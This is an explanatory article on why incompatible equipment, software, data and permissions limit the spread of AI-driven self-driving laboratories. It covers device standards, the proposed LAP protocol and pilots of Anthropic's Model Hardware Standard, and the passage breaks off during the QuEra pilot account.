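# Interoperability as the limit on scaling AI-driven experimentation across laboratories

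## Self-driving laboratories and what has to connect in them

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment based on earlier results and machines carry it out. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists build these laboratories for searches that take many similar trials, such as finding the best catalyst or the dose at which a drug stops cells from growing. In one well-known system, at Liverpool, a 1.75-metre mobile robot moved around a shared chemistry laboratory for eight days. It ran about 700 experiments and found a photocatalyst that improved efficiency sixfold, according to *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how AI agents should communicate with instruments.

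Most self-driving laboratories still run only the kind of experiment they were built for, and moving a method from one laboratory to another usually takes engineering work. They lack interoperability, the ability of equipment, software and data from different makers or laboratories to work together without custom engineering. Researchers disagree about how much this lack explains the slow spread of automated experimentation.

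### The closed loop and its parts

A self-driving laboratory plans an experiment, runs it, measures the outcome, analyses the measurement, and uses the analysis to plan the next experiment. Chemists often call this the design-make-test-analyse cycle. *Towards a modular architecture for science factories* (Vescovi, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2023) describes a small teaching example of the full cycle from Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, in which a robot mixes coloured liquids until the mixture matches a target colour. A plate crane fetches an empty plate, a robotic arm carries it to a liquid handler (a pipetting robot), the handler mixes a batch of colours, and the arm takes the plate to a camera. A program compares the photograph with the target and picks the next batch. With 128 samples in total, small batches generally came closer to the target than large ones because the program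 could adjust its choices more often, but they took longer because the arm had to make more trips.

The planner is the algorithm that picks the next batch. Orchestration software schedules and coordinates instruments, robots and data in one workflow. Each instrument has a driver, software that translates general commands from the orchestration software into ones that instrument accepts. The arm and the crane are the sample transport, and the data store is a searchable online archive of photographs and results.

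Differences between instruments show up in their drivers. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pump in a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan. The pump acts only on a string of raw bytes, while the scientist wants to write something like "dispense 0.7 at flow rate 4". How hard a driver is to write depends heavily on the instrument's maker. Vescovi and colleagues connected 15 instruments and found that those with a ready-made Python library were the easiest. Instruments with a serial port and a documented list of commands took somewhat more work. One of the hardest was a plate reader that they could reach only from one programming language and one version of Microsoft's .NET software.

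The planner is much easier to exchange because it only takes in numbers and returns suggestions. In the colour experiment, the Argonne group could swap one planning algorithm for another. *NIMO Controller* (2026) goes further by presenting planners and laboratory hardware to the orchestration software as separate tools with a common interface. This difference is a large part of why people suspect that the connections, not the planner, limit progress.

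### Five levels at which two laboratories can fail to fit

The lowest level is physical. Laboratory plates have a standard footprint of 127.76 by 85.48 mm so that machines from different makers can pass them along, but this doesn't guarantee that a robot arm can move a plate directly from one machine to the next. In *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent ran a chain of instruments at the University of Toronto. The arm could not load the plate reader with the grip it had used to load the plate sealer, so it had to set the plate down in an intermediate holder and pick it up again along its short side.

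Device control also varies between instruments, in both units and timing. Some centrifuges take a speed in revolutions per minute and others a relative centrifugal force, in multiples of gravity. The force is about 0.00001118 times the rotor's radius in centimetres times the square of the speed. A bare "3000" copied from one machine to another can therefore produce roughly 1,000 times gravity on a rotor with a 10 cm radius, or 1,500 on one with a 15 cm radius, if the machine reads it as revolutions per minute, and 3,000 times gravity if the machine reads it as force. Yang and colleagues, who give the centrifuge as an example, also describe a mismatch of timing. Some instruments offer a command that holds the program until the previous step has finished, while others return at once, so a script written for the first kind may start the next step too early on the second.

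A third kind of mismatch is in the procedure, the ordered steps of the experiment. "Incubate for 24 hours" is ambiguous because the 24 hours may start at the command or when the chamber is stable. Yang and colleagues note that some incubator manuals advise waiting at least two hours after the display reaches its set temperature. "Wash plate" is even more ambiguous, because the amount of liquid left behind depends on how far the washer's needles descend, and each machine may use its own default depth.

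Laboratories also have to exchange data and metadata, the record of conditions, units, calibration and origin that others need to interpret a measurement. In *Absolute protein quantification using fluorescence measurements with FPCountR*, researchers measured the same bacterial cultures on two plate readers at a range of settings. The uncalibrated fluorescence values differed by about 1.5-fold to 130-fold and became comparable only after calibration. Cloudiness, the usual measure of how many bacteria a liquid holds, has the same problem. Beal, Farny and colleagues (2020) addressed it in *Robust estimation of bacterial cell count from optical density* with calibration trials across 244 laboratories. The information needed for a correction is often missing. *UniLabOS* (2025), which describes an operating system for laboratories, reports that device settings and calibration states are frequently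 recorded in free-text notes or not at all.

A shared file format does not ensure that programs interpret data the same way. *Semantic Interoperability in Federated Digital Twin Systems* (2026) uses the example of a factory that reads a supplier's "capacity" to distinguish three tests: whether the message arrives, whether the receiving program finds the number in the right field, and whether it connects "capacity" with its own term, "throughput rate". A program can pass the first two and fail the third. Laboratory data exchange has the same problem. *The AnIML Ontology* (2026) finds that the core elements of an established format for analytical measurements have different meanings in different contexts, so fixed rules cannot reliably translate them.

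The last level is permission, which physical connections and shared file formats don't provide. An AI agent working for a scientist at one university may need to operate an instrument at another. The scientist's own login gives too much access for too long for the host to accept it from a program, and the host may have nothing narrower to issue. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap from a network of researchers who want to connect such laboratories, calls delegated authority the most-cited obstacle for agents that work across facilities. Delegation also raises questions of liability and intellectual property. For dangerous steps, Zhu and colleagues propose a signed human approval that is valid only for a single task with exactly the stated settings. Their design is a specification that has not yet been implemented.

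Progress across the levels is uneven. The roadmap's own July 2026 scorecard rates common instrument interfaces and complete workflows across institutions as partly achieved, and shared data networks as still open. It lists identity and governance for agents across institutions only as a new milestone.

### A running example: one assay, two laboratories

The following case is an illustration. Laboratory A has automated a dose-response assay, a test of how strongly a drug acts on cells at different concentrations. A liquid handler dilutes the drug in steps and adds it to cells in a plate, an arm moves the plate to an incubator and later to a plate reader, and the reader measures a fluorescent signal that tracks the number of living cells. Real assays look much like this. In *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays*, the first centre tested a cancer drug at eight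 concentrations between 0.33 nanomolar and 1 micromolar and fitted an S-shaped curve to the counts of living cells. A common form of that curve is

signal = bottom + (top − bottom) / (1 + (c / EC50)^h)

where c is the concentration, h the steepness, and EC50 the concentration that gives half the full effect. The EC50 is the answer the scientist wants. In a self-driving version, the planner looks at the first curve and puts the next concentrations where the curve is least certain.

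Laboratory B wants to run the assay on its own machines. Adapting a procedure from one laboratory's equipment to another's is called porting, and in this case it affects every level.

| Level | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | What must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Arm loads the reader with its usual grip | Reader takes the plate short side first | A holder for re-gripping; new arm positions; new plate and deck measurements |
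| Device control | Handler senses pressure and reports a failed uptake of liquid | Low-cost handler without that sensor | New drivers; a camera or another check in place of the sensor |
| Procedure | Incubation time counts from a stable 37 °C | Timer starts with the command | Start conditions, mixing and pipetting heights written out in full |
| Data and metadata | Reader's own fluorescence units, one fixed gain | Different filters, gain and file layout | Calibration against a common standard; settings stored with each reading |
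| Permission | Planner runs under a staff account | No account for outside software | A limited credential; agreement on liability and on who owns the results |

The widely used Opentrons OT-2 lacks the pressure monitoring of Hamilton and Tecan liquid handlers, so a partial dispense or an air bubble can pass unnoticed (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026, *AEGIS*). A pipetting program written for one maker's robot also may not run on another's. The robots make nearly the same basic motions, but each maker's programming interface works only with its own machines (Wierenga, Golas and colleagues, 2023, *PyLabRobot*). Their open-source alternative lets a procedure refer to a container by its function and look up the actual plate in a description of the local deck. Someone still has to write that description and calibrate the positions.

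Some of these mismatches do more damage than others. If laboratory B's reader gives values 50 times as high as laboratory A's, the top and bottom of the curve both rise 50-fold and the EC50 stays the same, provided the detector does not saturate. The difference matters only when somebody pools the raw readings or gives laboratory B's numbers to a planner fitted to laboratory A's. A pipetting error is more serious because it changes the doses. In a threefold dilution series with eight concentrations, each step mixes one part of drug solution into two parts of clean liquid. If laboratory B's handler picks up 10% too little at every transfer, each step multiplies the concentration by 0.9/2.9 instead of 1/3, and after seven steps the weakest dose is about 39% below its label. The curve still looks normal. A plate that won't fit in the reader stops the run and somebody fixes it, whereas errors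 in the procedure or the metadata tend to produce a plausible number.

Vescovi and colleagues used one set of machines at Argonne to develop an assay of how treatments affect bacterial growth, then transferred it to another laboratory there that had a different liquid handler and plate mover. They had to change only the machine names in the workflow. This is good evidence that well-made drivers can handle differences between devices, but weaker evidence that workflows would transfer as easily between unrelated laboratories, because both laboratories belonged to one institution and one group had already written the drivers for both sets of equipment.

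### What "bottleneck" means, and three claims that use the word

A bottleneck is the constraint whose easing would raise output most if everything else stayed the same. Suppose laboratory A's handler can prepare four plates an hour, its arm can move six and its reader can measure ten, so the laboratory finishes four. Doubling the reader's speed would not change output, but doubling the handler's speed would raise it to six, at which point the arm becomes the bottleneck. A task can therefore be slow, expensive and unpopular without being the bottleneck, and removing a bottleneck may raise output less than its size suggested. Comparing different kinds of constraints, such as missing drivers and scarce technicians, also requires a common measure, for example how far the same sum of money would ease each one.

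The definition of a bottleneck is useful only when the output is specified, and writers on this subject mean different outputs, so their claims can all be true. Bai and colleagues call laboratory flexibility the bottleneck because adapting an existing system to a new experiment takes so much manual engineering. Yang and colleagues apply the word to the lack of shared abstractions for controlling instruments, and stress that an agent that works in one laboratory cannot simply be moved to another. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues see verifying discoveries as the limit on autonomous science as a whole.

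There are three separate claims about integration. The first is that it limits how fast one laboratory can be built or refitted. Records of how engineers spent their time are relevant evidence, though a large share of hours spent on integration does not by itself prove that it is the bottleneck. The second is that integration limits how far a working method spreads, which can be tested by observing what happens when other laboratories try to adopt the method. The third and broadest claim is that integration limits how much science gets done overall.

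The build claim alone gives little support to the output claim. A laboratory might spend a year on drivers and then run productively for ten, so faster integration would produce its results sooner without adding many more. The spread claim can fail even if the build claim holds, because a laboratory can avoid incompatible equipment by buying the same machines as the original laboratory or by sending its samples to a cloud laboratory, a central automated facility that runs experiments sent to it as code. Even if methods spread freely, the additional experiments might be badly chosen, or nobody might have time to check them.

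### Five positions

The interoperability position is that incompatible equipment, software and data are the main limit, and that common interfaces would enable more experimental work than better planners would. A newer view is that integration has been expensive, but that coding agents, AI models that write, run and correct programs to reach a goal, will make it cheap with or without common standards. Others think the limit is the physical work itself and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people use at the bench but have not written down. A fourth group thinks laboratories can already produce more candidate results than anyone can select well or verify. The last position is that the limit is financial and organisational, and depends on who pays for equipment, who maintains it, and whether institutions have any reason to share.

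Much of the disagreement is about what would happen if every instrument in laboratory B accepted laboratory A's commands. Those who see interoperability as the main limit expect A's assay to run in B and give the same EC50, while those who stress bench skill expect it to run but give a different one. People who expect coding agents to connect the instruments doubt that laboratories need to agree on commands at all. Whether they are right depends on whether an agent can also handle a machine that fails without reporting an error. Even if the assay works, twice as many dose-response curves may not produce twice as many findings that hold up, and laboratory B may lack the money, staff or permission to run it.

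## The case that incompatible equipment, software and data are the main limit

People who hold this view argue that planners are general and keep improving without any laboratory work. A link between software and an instrument, however, works for only one machine under one control program, and engineers usually write it by hand. When engineers at a second laboratory with different machines want to use a method, they have to write the links again. A method can therefore spread only as fast as people rebuild its links, even if planners improve.

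Zhu and colleagues make this argument to support their proposed Lab Agent Protocol (LAP). They review well-known systems and find custom connections in each. Coscientist, an AI agent that planned and ran chemical reactions in a commercial cloud laboratory, had to work through the manufacturer's documentation for every new instrument. The developers of ChemCrow, another chemistry agent, had to connect each of its 18 tools separately. Laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka ran a joint search for laser materials on software that already used a published device standard. Even there, according to Zhu and colleagues, engineers connected the sites with custom work that would not carry over to another laboratory.

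These examples show that custom links are common. It is harder to show that the need for them holds other laboratories back, because a laboratory that lacks the money, staff or interest to automate will also have no links. The argument therefore also depends on the assumption that many more laboratories would automate if connecting the machines were cheap.

### Who makes the argument and what they want

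*Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop* (Ferreira da Silva, Moore and colleagues, 2024) summarises a two-day meeting of materials scientists, chemists and computer scientists in Denver. It reports that people run most experiments locally, through manufacturers' control screens or through programming interfaces with few functions, and collect the measurements by hand. The participants wanted standard interfaces, as well as middleware (software connecting scientists' programs to manufacturers' control systems) so that manufacturers would not have to change their products.

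Many of the same people then wrote a roadmap for the Autonomous Interconnected Science Lab Ecosystem (AISLE), a network that aims to connect such laboratories (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2025, *A Grassroots Network and Community Roadmap for Interconnected Autonomous Science Laboratories*). They call the existing laboratories "isolated islands" that cannot collaborate across institutions. They propose a consortium to agree on common instrument interfaces, and later instruments that describe their own capabilities and calibrate themselves when plugged in. Their target is over 30% fewer experiments when three or more facilities share findings in real time. They concede that intellectual property and liability for failures across institutions will also constrain real deployments. The network's 2026 roadmap puts more weight on verification.

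The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a historical explanation in its programme description, *Development of Standards to Support a Modular and Autonomous Laboratory Ecosystem*. For most of the past century, makers designed instruments for human operators, and people who wanted to run them with software have relied on "fragile hacks rather than robust interfaces". NIST considers the lack of a standard ecosystem a major obstacle to industrial adoption. It is working on standards for sample handling, instrument control, data and algorithm integration.

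Biologists can put most samples in a standard plate, but materials scientists work with thin films, solid pieces and powders. To handle these, NIST wants a series of universal holders modeled on USB-C, a standard that lets a device support some functions and not others. One instrument might accept only films and another all three kinds of sample, while some holders might tolerate heating and others only room temperature. An X-ray diffractometer, which identifies crystals from the way they scatter X-rays, could probably measure a sample in its holder, but a machine that tests the material inside a battery would have to take it out of the holder first.

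NIST also argues that algorithms do not yet move easily between autonomous systems, which complicates the premise that planners are already general. It attributes this partly to experimenters lacking a common high-level way to state a problem. Scientists who simulate materials have one in the Atomic Simulation Environment, which lets them describe a problem once and solve it with different programs. This extends the interoperability argument more than it refutes it, because somebody still has to describe each laboratory to the algorithm, even if the algorithm itself is easy to exchange.

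Chinese standards bodies took up the same problem in 2026. 沈 (2026), in *北京市发布自主实验室标准框架* ("Beijing publishes a standards framework for autonomous laboratories"), described a framework the city presented on 21 August. One of its four layers lets devices with different interfaces all connect in the same way. The other three manage resources and data, run the experiments, and control safety. Beijing had also recently secured approval for the country's first national standard project on autonomous laboratories. In October the China National Institute of Standardization published its own framework with a staged roadmap. According to 李 (2026), in *减少重复开发和建设成本，我国启动自主实验室标准体系研制工作* ("China starts work on standards for autonomous laboratories to cut repeated development and construction costs"), equipment and software from different makers often lack a common language, which makes it harder for the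 technology to move beyond a few demonstration laboratories. The institute is still developing the standards, which will cover terms, device interfaces and experimental data.

Most of these people write standards or build software meant to make laboratory systems compatible, so they have a reason to look for interface problems. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the experience of laboratories that tried to adopt a method and had to abandon it because the machines could not be connected.

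### How many drivers a common language would save

Zhu and colleagues also use a familiar count from software engineering. If n control programs must each run m instruments without a common language, they need n × m drivers. With a common language, each program needs one connection to it and each instrument needs one adapter, for a total of n + m pieces of software. For 10 programs and 40 instruments, that is 50 pieces of software instead of 400.

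The figure of 400 applies only if every program has to run every instrument. In practice, a laboratory needs drivers only for the instruments it owns. A laboratory with one control program and 40 kinds of instrument writes 40 drivers, and a common language would raise its total to 41. A common language saves work when several laboratories own the same kinds of instrument and share the adapters. In the invented cases below, each laboratory has its own control program.

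| Case | Custom drivers | Common language, shared adapters | Common language, no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 laboratories, each with the same 40 kinds of instrument | 400 | 50 | 410 |
| 10 laboratories, each with 15 of the 40 kinds | 150 | 50 | 160 |
| 10 laboratories, each with 4 kinds that no other has | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 laboratory with 40 kinds | 40 | 41 | 41 |

Ten laboratories with 15 kinds of instrument each would save two-thirds of the work by sharing adapters, but would do slightly more work than before if they didn't share them. A manufacturer that ships the adapter with the instrument saves the same amount of work, because it writes the adapter once for all its customers. The count treats every driver as equal work, although the Argonne group found some instruments much harder to connect than others.

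Sharing is easier to arrange inside one company. In slides on SiLA, a device standard, Roche says its engineers had a system running within two weeks because they reused existing drivers and methods. They also 3D-printed the base for a plate stacker from a template file, so some of the speed came from copying hardware.

Laboratories can also share drivers by adopting the same control software. Synchrotrons, large facilities that produce intense X-rays for many experimental stations called beamlines, have done this widely. Many already ran on a common control system, EPICS. A package called Ophyd represents each EPICS device as the same sort of Python object, and another called Bluesky runs the measurements. Zhu and colleagues report that 26 of the 28 beamlines at Brookhaven National Laboratory's synchrotron use both packages, and that facilities elsewhere in the United States, in Canada and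 in Britain have adopted them.

This is probably the best evidence for the interoperability position, because the software spread between institutions where a common layer existed. But synchrotrons are a favourable case. They own similar equipment and already shared a control system before Bluesky, so they resemble the first row of the table more than most chemistry or biology laboratories do. Bluesky also concentrates on measurement, while a laboratory that makes materials has to connect furnaces, powder dispensers and robot arms as well.

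### What the A-Lab had to connect

Zhu and colleagues use Berkeley's A-Lab as their main example of custom links. Its machines make materials by weighing, mixing and heating powders, then grind the product and measure it by X-ray diffraction. Zhu and colleagues report that the lab's software, AlabOS, runs 28 devices of 16 types, each through a hand-written adapter.

In *AlabOS*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2024), who built the software, list 28 devices of 16 types, but only 21 devices of 12 types have working links to hardware. Each type is a separate piece of Python code, so four box furnaces of the same model count as one type. The other four types, which account for seven devices, exist only in the software and track the state of the laboratory. One of them counts the clean sample holders left for the diffractometer and alerts somebody when none remain.

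Four of those 12 types run on Arduino boards, cheap programmable controllers common in self-built equipment. The Berkeley group probably built these devices itself, in which case it would have had to write their interfaces even if every instrument maker followed a standard. The other eight types use commercial products: a powder-dosing system, two models of furnace, two robot arms of the same model, a diffractometer, a scale and a vial labeller. Zhu and colleagues' description is fair for these eight. The group had to use at least five communication methods, none of which was SiLA 2 or OPC UA LADS, the two main standards for laboratory devices.

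Once these links were in place, the A-Lab made about 3,500 samples in a year and a half. The A-Lab is better evidence that integration slows the building of a laboratory than that it limits output afterwards.

AlabOS also contains much that a common command language would not supply. The group had to define 289 positions where a device can hold a sample. The task that grinds a heated sample back into powder has 15 routines for requesting human help when something goes wrong, and the diffraction task has 11. Errors occurred in about 4% of 2,818 grinding tasks and 5% of 2,658 diffraction tasks, and about 1% of each failed completely. A common interface could report a robot arm's failure to pick up a sample in the same form everywhere, but somebody would still have to decide what the laboratory should do next.

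### Why device standards have spread slowly

Several standards already address parts of the problem, and none covers all of it. The table draws largely on Zhu and colleagues' review.

| Standard | What it makes common | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SCPI | Text commands for electronic test equipment such as oscilloscopes | Chemistry and life-science instruments; what the replies mean |
| SiLA 2 | Machine-readable descriptions of an instrument's commands and data | Reservation of instruments; uncertainty of results |
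| OPC UA LADS | Device states, programs and results, on top of an industrial standard | Machine-readable meaning; samples and consumables |
| AnIML | Records of finished analytical measurements | Control of the instrument |
| Allotrope | A file format and about 5,000 defined terms for measurements | Control of the instrument; full tools for laboratories outside its consortium |

SiLA 2 is the most mature open standard for laboratory devices. An instrument that follows it runs a small server program that lists the instrument's features, units and permitted values. A control program can read this list and build its commands from it, as UniteLabs' *End Times Are Nigh for the ‘Fragmentation Tax’* (2026) explains. UniteLabs sells instrument connections and helps maintain SiLA 2.

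Figures on adoption are rough. SLAS, the Society for Laboratory Automation and Screening, rates SiLA 2 at 4 out of 5 for adoption, 4 for coverage and 3 for vendor support. A 3 for vendor support means major makers of automation equipment have adopted the standard, and a 5 means all of them have. SLAS's *OPC UA LADS* rates that newer standard, released in January 2024, at 1 on all three measures. SLAS asks people who regularly work with a standard to rate it, so these are opinions, not counts of instruments.

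Berger surveyed manufacturers of benchtop equipment at a 2024 trade fair for *Assessment and pilot lab automation solution for pRED Building 12*, a master's thesis carried out at Roche, and similarly found growing support for SiLA 2, with LADS less established. SiLA 2's rating of 4 for adoption and the complaint that every link is custom can both be true if large companies use the standard while many instruments, such as those in the A-Lab, still connect in other ways.

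Equipment makers have only a weak incentive to adopt standard interfaces. They pay for the interface, while their customers get most of the savings. A proprietary interface also makes it harder for customers to buy their next machine from a competitor. However, NIST expects a standard to give makers a more secure market and spare them the cost and liability of custom engineering. Berger's interviews with integrators and standards organisations also suggest that user demand strongly influences what makers support. The thesis therefore recommends that Roche ask for SiLA 2 whenever it invites offers for new instruments.

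Some large customers have begun to apply that pressure. According to UniteLabs, automation leads at Roche, Bayer, Takeda, BioNTech, Lonza, Novo Nordisk and the Botnar Institute signed a letter of intent in July 2026 that would require open connections on new equipment by 2027. They object to a "fragmentation tax", a cost that returns with every new device, software update or change of supplier. They want instruments with built-in SiLA 2 and LADS support, public documentation and no recurring connectivity fees. UniteLabs stands to gain from such a rule, and a letter of intent does not bind purchasing departments, but the people who signed it could make open connections a condition of sale.

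Even if every new instrument complied from 2027, laboratories would keep their old ones for years. Berger connected a balance and a pH meter to SiLA 2, which meant writing a server program for each, and found older instruments difficult to adapt. Labhoo, which runs an initiative for sharing SiLA drivers, argues that a standard helps only when a wide selection of instruments supports it. Early adopters therefore benefit least while paying the most for drivers. Labhoo proposes that users who need a driver for an older instrument find a developer through its platform and share the cost.

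A shared set of commands also doesn't define what the commands and results mean. The OPC Foundation, which maintains OPC UA, says in its LADS specification that future versions may link the entries in a device's description to shared machine-readable vocabularies. It leaves samples and consumables to a possible later part. Engineers can already combine device standards with shared vocabularies. The OPC Foundation describes a demonstration that attached Allotrope's terms to live data from LADS devices. To do the same, laboratories have to agree on both how a device delivers a value and what to call it.

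How much this matters depends on the command. If a SiLA 2 description includes the unit of a centrifuge's speed, "3000" is no longer ambiguous, but units do not define "wash plate". In the dose-response assay, a device standard would let laboratory A's software start laboratory B's reader and collect its readings, but the readings would still need calibration.

### What LAP would add for AI agents

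Zhu and colleagues also think existing standards are poorly suited to AI agents. The standards suit a program whose commands are set in advance, but an agent starts with a goal and has to find out what the instrument can do, whether it is free and whether the planned action is safe. Agents already have common protocols for using software tools and for communicating with one another, and LAP would add one for instruments. Each machine would have a program, called an instrument agent, that translates requests into commands the machine accepts.

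The instrument agent publishes a signed description of the machine's capabilities and limits. For an X-ray diffractometer, this could include a permitted range of 5 to 120 degrees for the starting angle, a requirement that the door be closed, and the date of the last calibration. A scientist's agent can request "a fine-step powder pattern" in ordinary language. The instrument agent then returns a structured proposal, which might define "fine" as steps of 0.01 degrees, and the scientist's agent has to confirm it before the machine moves. If the request is only "scan this sample", the instrument agent prompts for the angles and the step size.

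LAP also standardizes how agents reserve instruments. AlabOS already handles reservations inside one laboratory. Its heating task reserves a furnace, then a robot arm to load it, releases the arm while the furnace runs, and reserves it again to unload. Agents from different institutions have no shared scheduler. Under LAP, an agent would reserve an instrument for a limited time and have to renew the reservation before it expired, so a crashed agent could not block the instrument indefinitely. The reservation can also include a spending limit.

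Each result must include units, an uncertainty estimate, a reference to the calibration and the settings used. An instrument agent must refuse a task if the calibration has expired. In the dose-response assay, these rules would make it harder to pool laboratory A's fluorescence readings with laboratory B's by mistake. They might not reveal that laboratory B's liquid handler picks up 10% too little, because a handler can drift while its calibration certificate is still valid.

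LAP would still require someone to write an adapter, called an instrument agent, for each kind of machine. Zhu and colleagues expect laboratories, consortia and open-source groups to do this first, with instrument makers taking over once there is demand. LAP would therefore face the same adoption problem as SiLA 2. It also lacks an agreed vocabulary for kinds of instrument, so two laboratories that use different names for the same kind of diffractometer could not find each other's machines through it.

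Zhu and colleagues base their case for LAP's benefits on its architecture, without an empirical test. Their planned first step is to simulate a diffractometer on a single laptop and automatically check that the reservation, approval and result messages work as specified. This would test the protocol's logic. Testing whether LAP makes methods spread faster would require several laboratories to connect real instruments with it and compare the effort with what it takes them now.

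## The case that AI agents are making integration cheap

People who hold this view accept that incompatible equipment has held laboratories back. A laboratory may own instruments from several decades, with connections that range from old serial ports to USB, Ethernet and manufacturers' private protocols. *UniLabOS* calls the custom drivers they need an "integration tax". But writing a driver mostly means reading a manual, producing code and correcting it until the instrument responds properly, and coding agents are now good at this kind of work. If they can do it for laboratory equipment, integration should keep getting easier as models improve, even if manufacturers never agree on a common standard.

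In the earlier case of ten laboratories with 15 kinds of instrument each, sharing adapters saved 100 drivers. If a person takes 40 hours to write a driver, sharing saves 4,000 hours. If an agent takes two hours, it saves 200. These times are invented, but they show how faster driver writing would make agreement less valuable.

The calculation leaves out testing. Somebody has to check each driver on the real machine, and an agent may not shorten that work much. If the check takes a person eight hours per driver, sharing would still save 1,000 hours.

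### How the Model Hardware Standard works

The most prominent attempt to connect AI agents to laboratory equipment is the Model Hardware Standard (MHS). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began it with HHMI Janelia, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. Anthropic opened a preview to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026 and plans to make the standard open source later. MHS combines a common form for drivers with AI agents that help write and then use them.

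Each device gets a driver with a small set of commands, such as "read" and "write". With an incubator, a program would use "read" to get the temperature and "write" to set it. The driver also lists the device on the network in a standard format, so agents and other devices can find it without a translation program.

Commands leave out much of what an operator knows, such as the weight of a robot arm, which matters for moving it safely. Users add this information in fields called tags, written in ordinary language. They can type it themselves or let an agent interview them about their equipment. In the dose-response example, laboratory B's staff could note in a tag that the incubator needs two hours to settle after its display reaches 37 °C.

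The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. According to *Holding the Light* (2026), the quantum computing company QuEra's account of its own pilot, MHS enforces these limits at the hardware interface, independently of the model. A driver should therefore block a robot arm from exceeding its speed limit even if the agent has a plausible reason for the command, but only if someone has entered the right limit.

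An agent can control the devices in three ways. The first is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to software tools and data. Through MCP, the agent can call a device's commands one at a time and look at each result before choosing the next command. The agent can also type commands at a command line, or write code files that chain commands for several devices. Code files suit long tasks and tasks that need faster reactions than a model can give.

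In Anthropic's tests, Claude often used the slower method to learn a task and then wrote a script to repeat it. To align a laser, it made an adjustment, checked through a camera how the beam had moved, and tried again. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command and no further reasoning by the model. *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the pilots by the software firm noze, describes the same pattern in all of them and calls it their most solid result. A fixed script is easy to inspect and behaves the same way each time. But it fits the equipment on which the agent developed it, so another laboratory might have to repeat the learning.

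MHS overlaps with existing proposals. A SiLA 2 device also lists its commands, but in a form meant for ordinary programs. MHS adds free text for a model to read. Zhu and colleagues propose LAP for a similar purpose, but several laboratories have already used MHS to run real equipment.

### What the pilots measured

Anthropic shared MHS with a few partners and published their accounts when it announced the preview. The table draws on Anthropic's summary and on noze's more detailed one.

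| Site | Equipment | Reported result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | Liquid handler, plate reader, robot arm and cameras on three computers | Drivers and orchestration in about eight hours; experiments about three times faster | Several weeks for a typical set-up by a vendor |
| HHMI Janelia | Microscope rig with seven vendor programs | A new camera connected in minutes | Several days before MHS |
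| University of Washington | Six instruments | All connected in under a week, including drivers | None |
| QuEra | Laser system on a test bench | Laser recovered in 695 of 700 trials | An earlier script, reportedly at 58% |
| Genentech | Liquid handler, robot arm and plate reader | Pipetting speeds that its experts found reasonable | An expert's transfers on the same plate |

Anthropic says MHS cuts integration time from weeks or months to "hours or minutes". The pilots support this for adding a single device to a working system. Complete systems took longer: eight hours at Carnegie Mellon, up to a week at Washington, and weeks at QuEra, though QuEra's time included developing and testing new control software. These are still large savings if integration usually takes as long as Anthropic says. But the partners were early collaborators with access to Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic had no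 reason to publicise a pilot that failed. The results are therefore better evidence of what a motivated team can achieve than of what an average laboratory should expect.

#### Carnegie Mellon

Carnegie Mellon's pilot is the closest to the dose-response assay that laboratory B wants to run. Its three main machines were controlled in different ways. The robot arm ran through a scheduler that monitored a folder for job files. The liquid handler accepted commands only through an older Windows scripting system, and the plate reader had no programming interface, only a graphical program. According to noze, writing the drivers and coordination software took about eight hours. gmagazine, which carried another summary of the same pilots, includes producing the finished dose-response curve in that time.

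The "several weeks" is the time vendors usually take, and nobody built the same system both ways to compare. A vendor's time may also include installation, training and acceptance tests. The threefold gain in speed is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic compares the new experiments with how the laboratory ran them before. If people had been carrying plates between the machines, any working automation might have brought much of the gain.

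The researchers also deliberately created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. A camera or a status message can reveal each of these faults in advance. A liquid handler that draws up too little is harder to catch because the error happens only once the experiment is under way.

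The agent checked the results. Its first dose-response run, with a top concentration of 200 micrograms per millilitre, saturated, and the fitted curve had an R² below 0.9 (an R² of 1 means the curve passes through every point). The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration and accepted the second run without human help.

This check would miss the earlier pipetting error, in which laboratory B's handler picks up 10% too little at every transfer. On a logarithmic scale, the error stretches the distance between neighbouring doses by 6.5% everywhere, so the points still lie on an S-shaped curve and R² does not change. But if the true EC50 is a hundredth of the top dose, the laboratory would report a value about 32% too high. To find the error, somebody would have to measure the volumes or run a drug with a known EC50.

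#### Janelia and Washington

At Janelia, Virginie Ruetten studies how sleep helps the body recover from stress. Her microscope rig needed seven programs from different vendors, which she had to start in a fixed order. With MHS, the devices keep their current settings and readings in one table in the computer's memory that any program can read. Ruetten reports that the work of adding a device no longer increases with the number already there.

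A common language also reduces the work of integration, because seven devices could need up to 21 links to one another but only seven to a shared table. In *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026), Arco Bast, the Janelia scientist who came up with the shared table, explains that each device connects once and that the agent speeds up the set-up. The table would reduce the number of links even if people wrote all the drivers by hand. Janelia's experience therefore supports the argument for common interfaces at least as much as the argument that agents make them unnecessary.

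In the Washington pilot, PhD student Zihao Song connected six instruments in under a week, or roughly a day each, including the time to write the drivers. Song also had an agent monitor a qPCR run, which copies a DNA sequence through cycles of heating and cooling, and stop it at the right moment.

#### QuEra

QuEra's quantum computers use lasers to control atoms, and each laser has to hold a very precise frequency. Vibration or a change in temperature can shift it. The laser may then appear stable at the wrong frequency, so recovery has to include checking it against an absolute reference. The recovery takes an expert 5 to 10 minutes, sometimes after driving to the laboratory at night.

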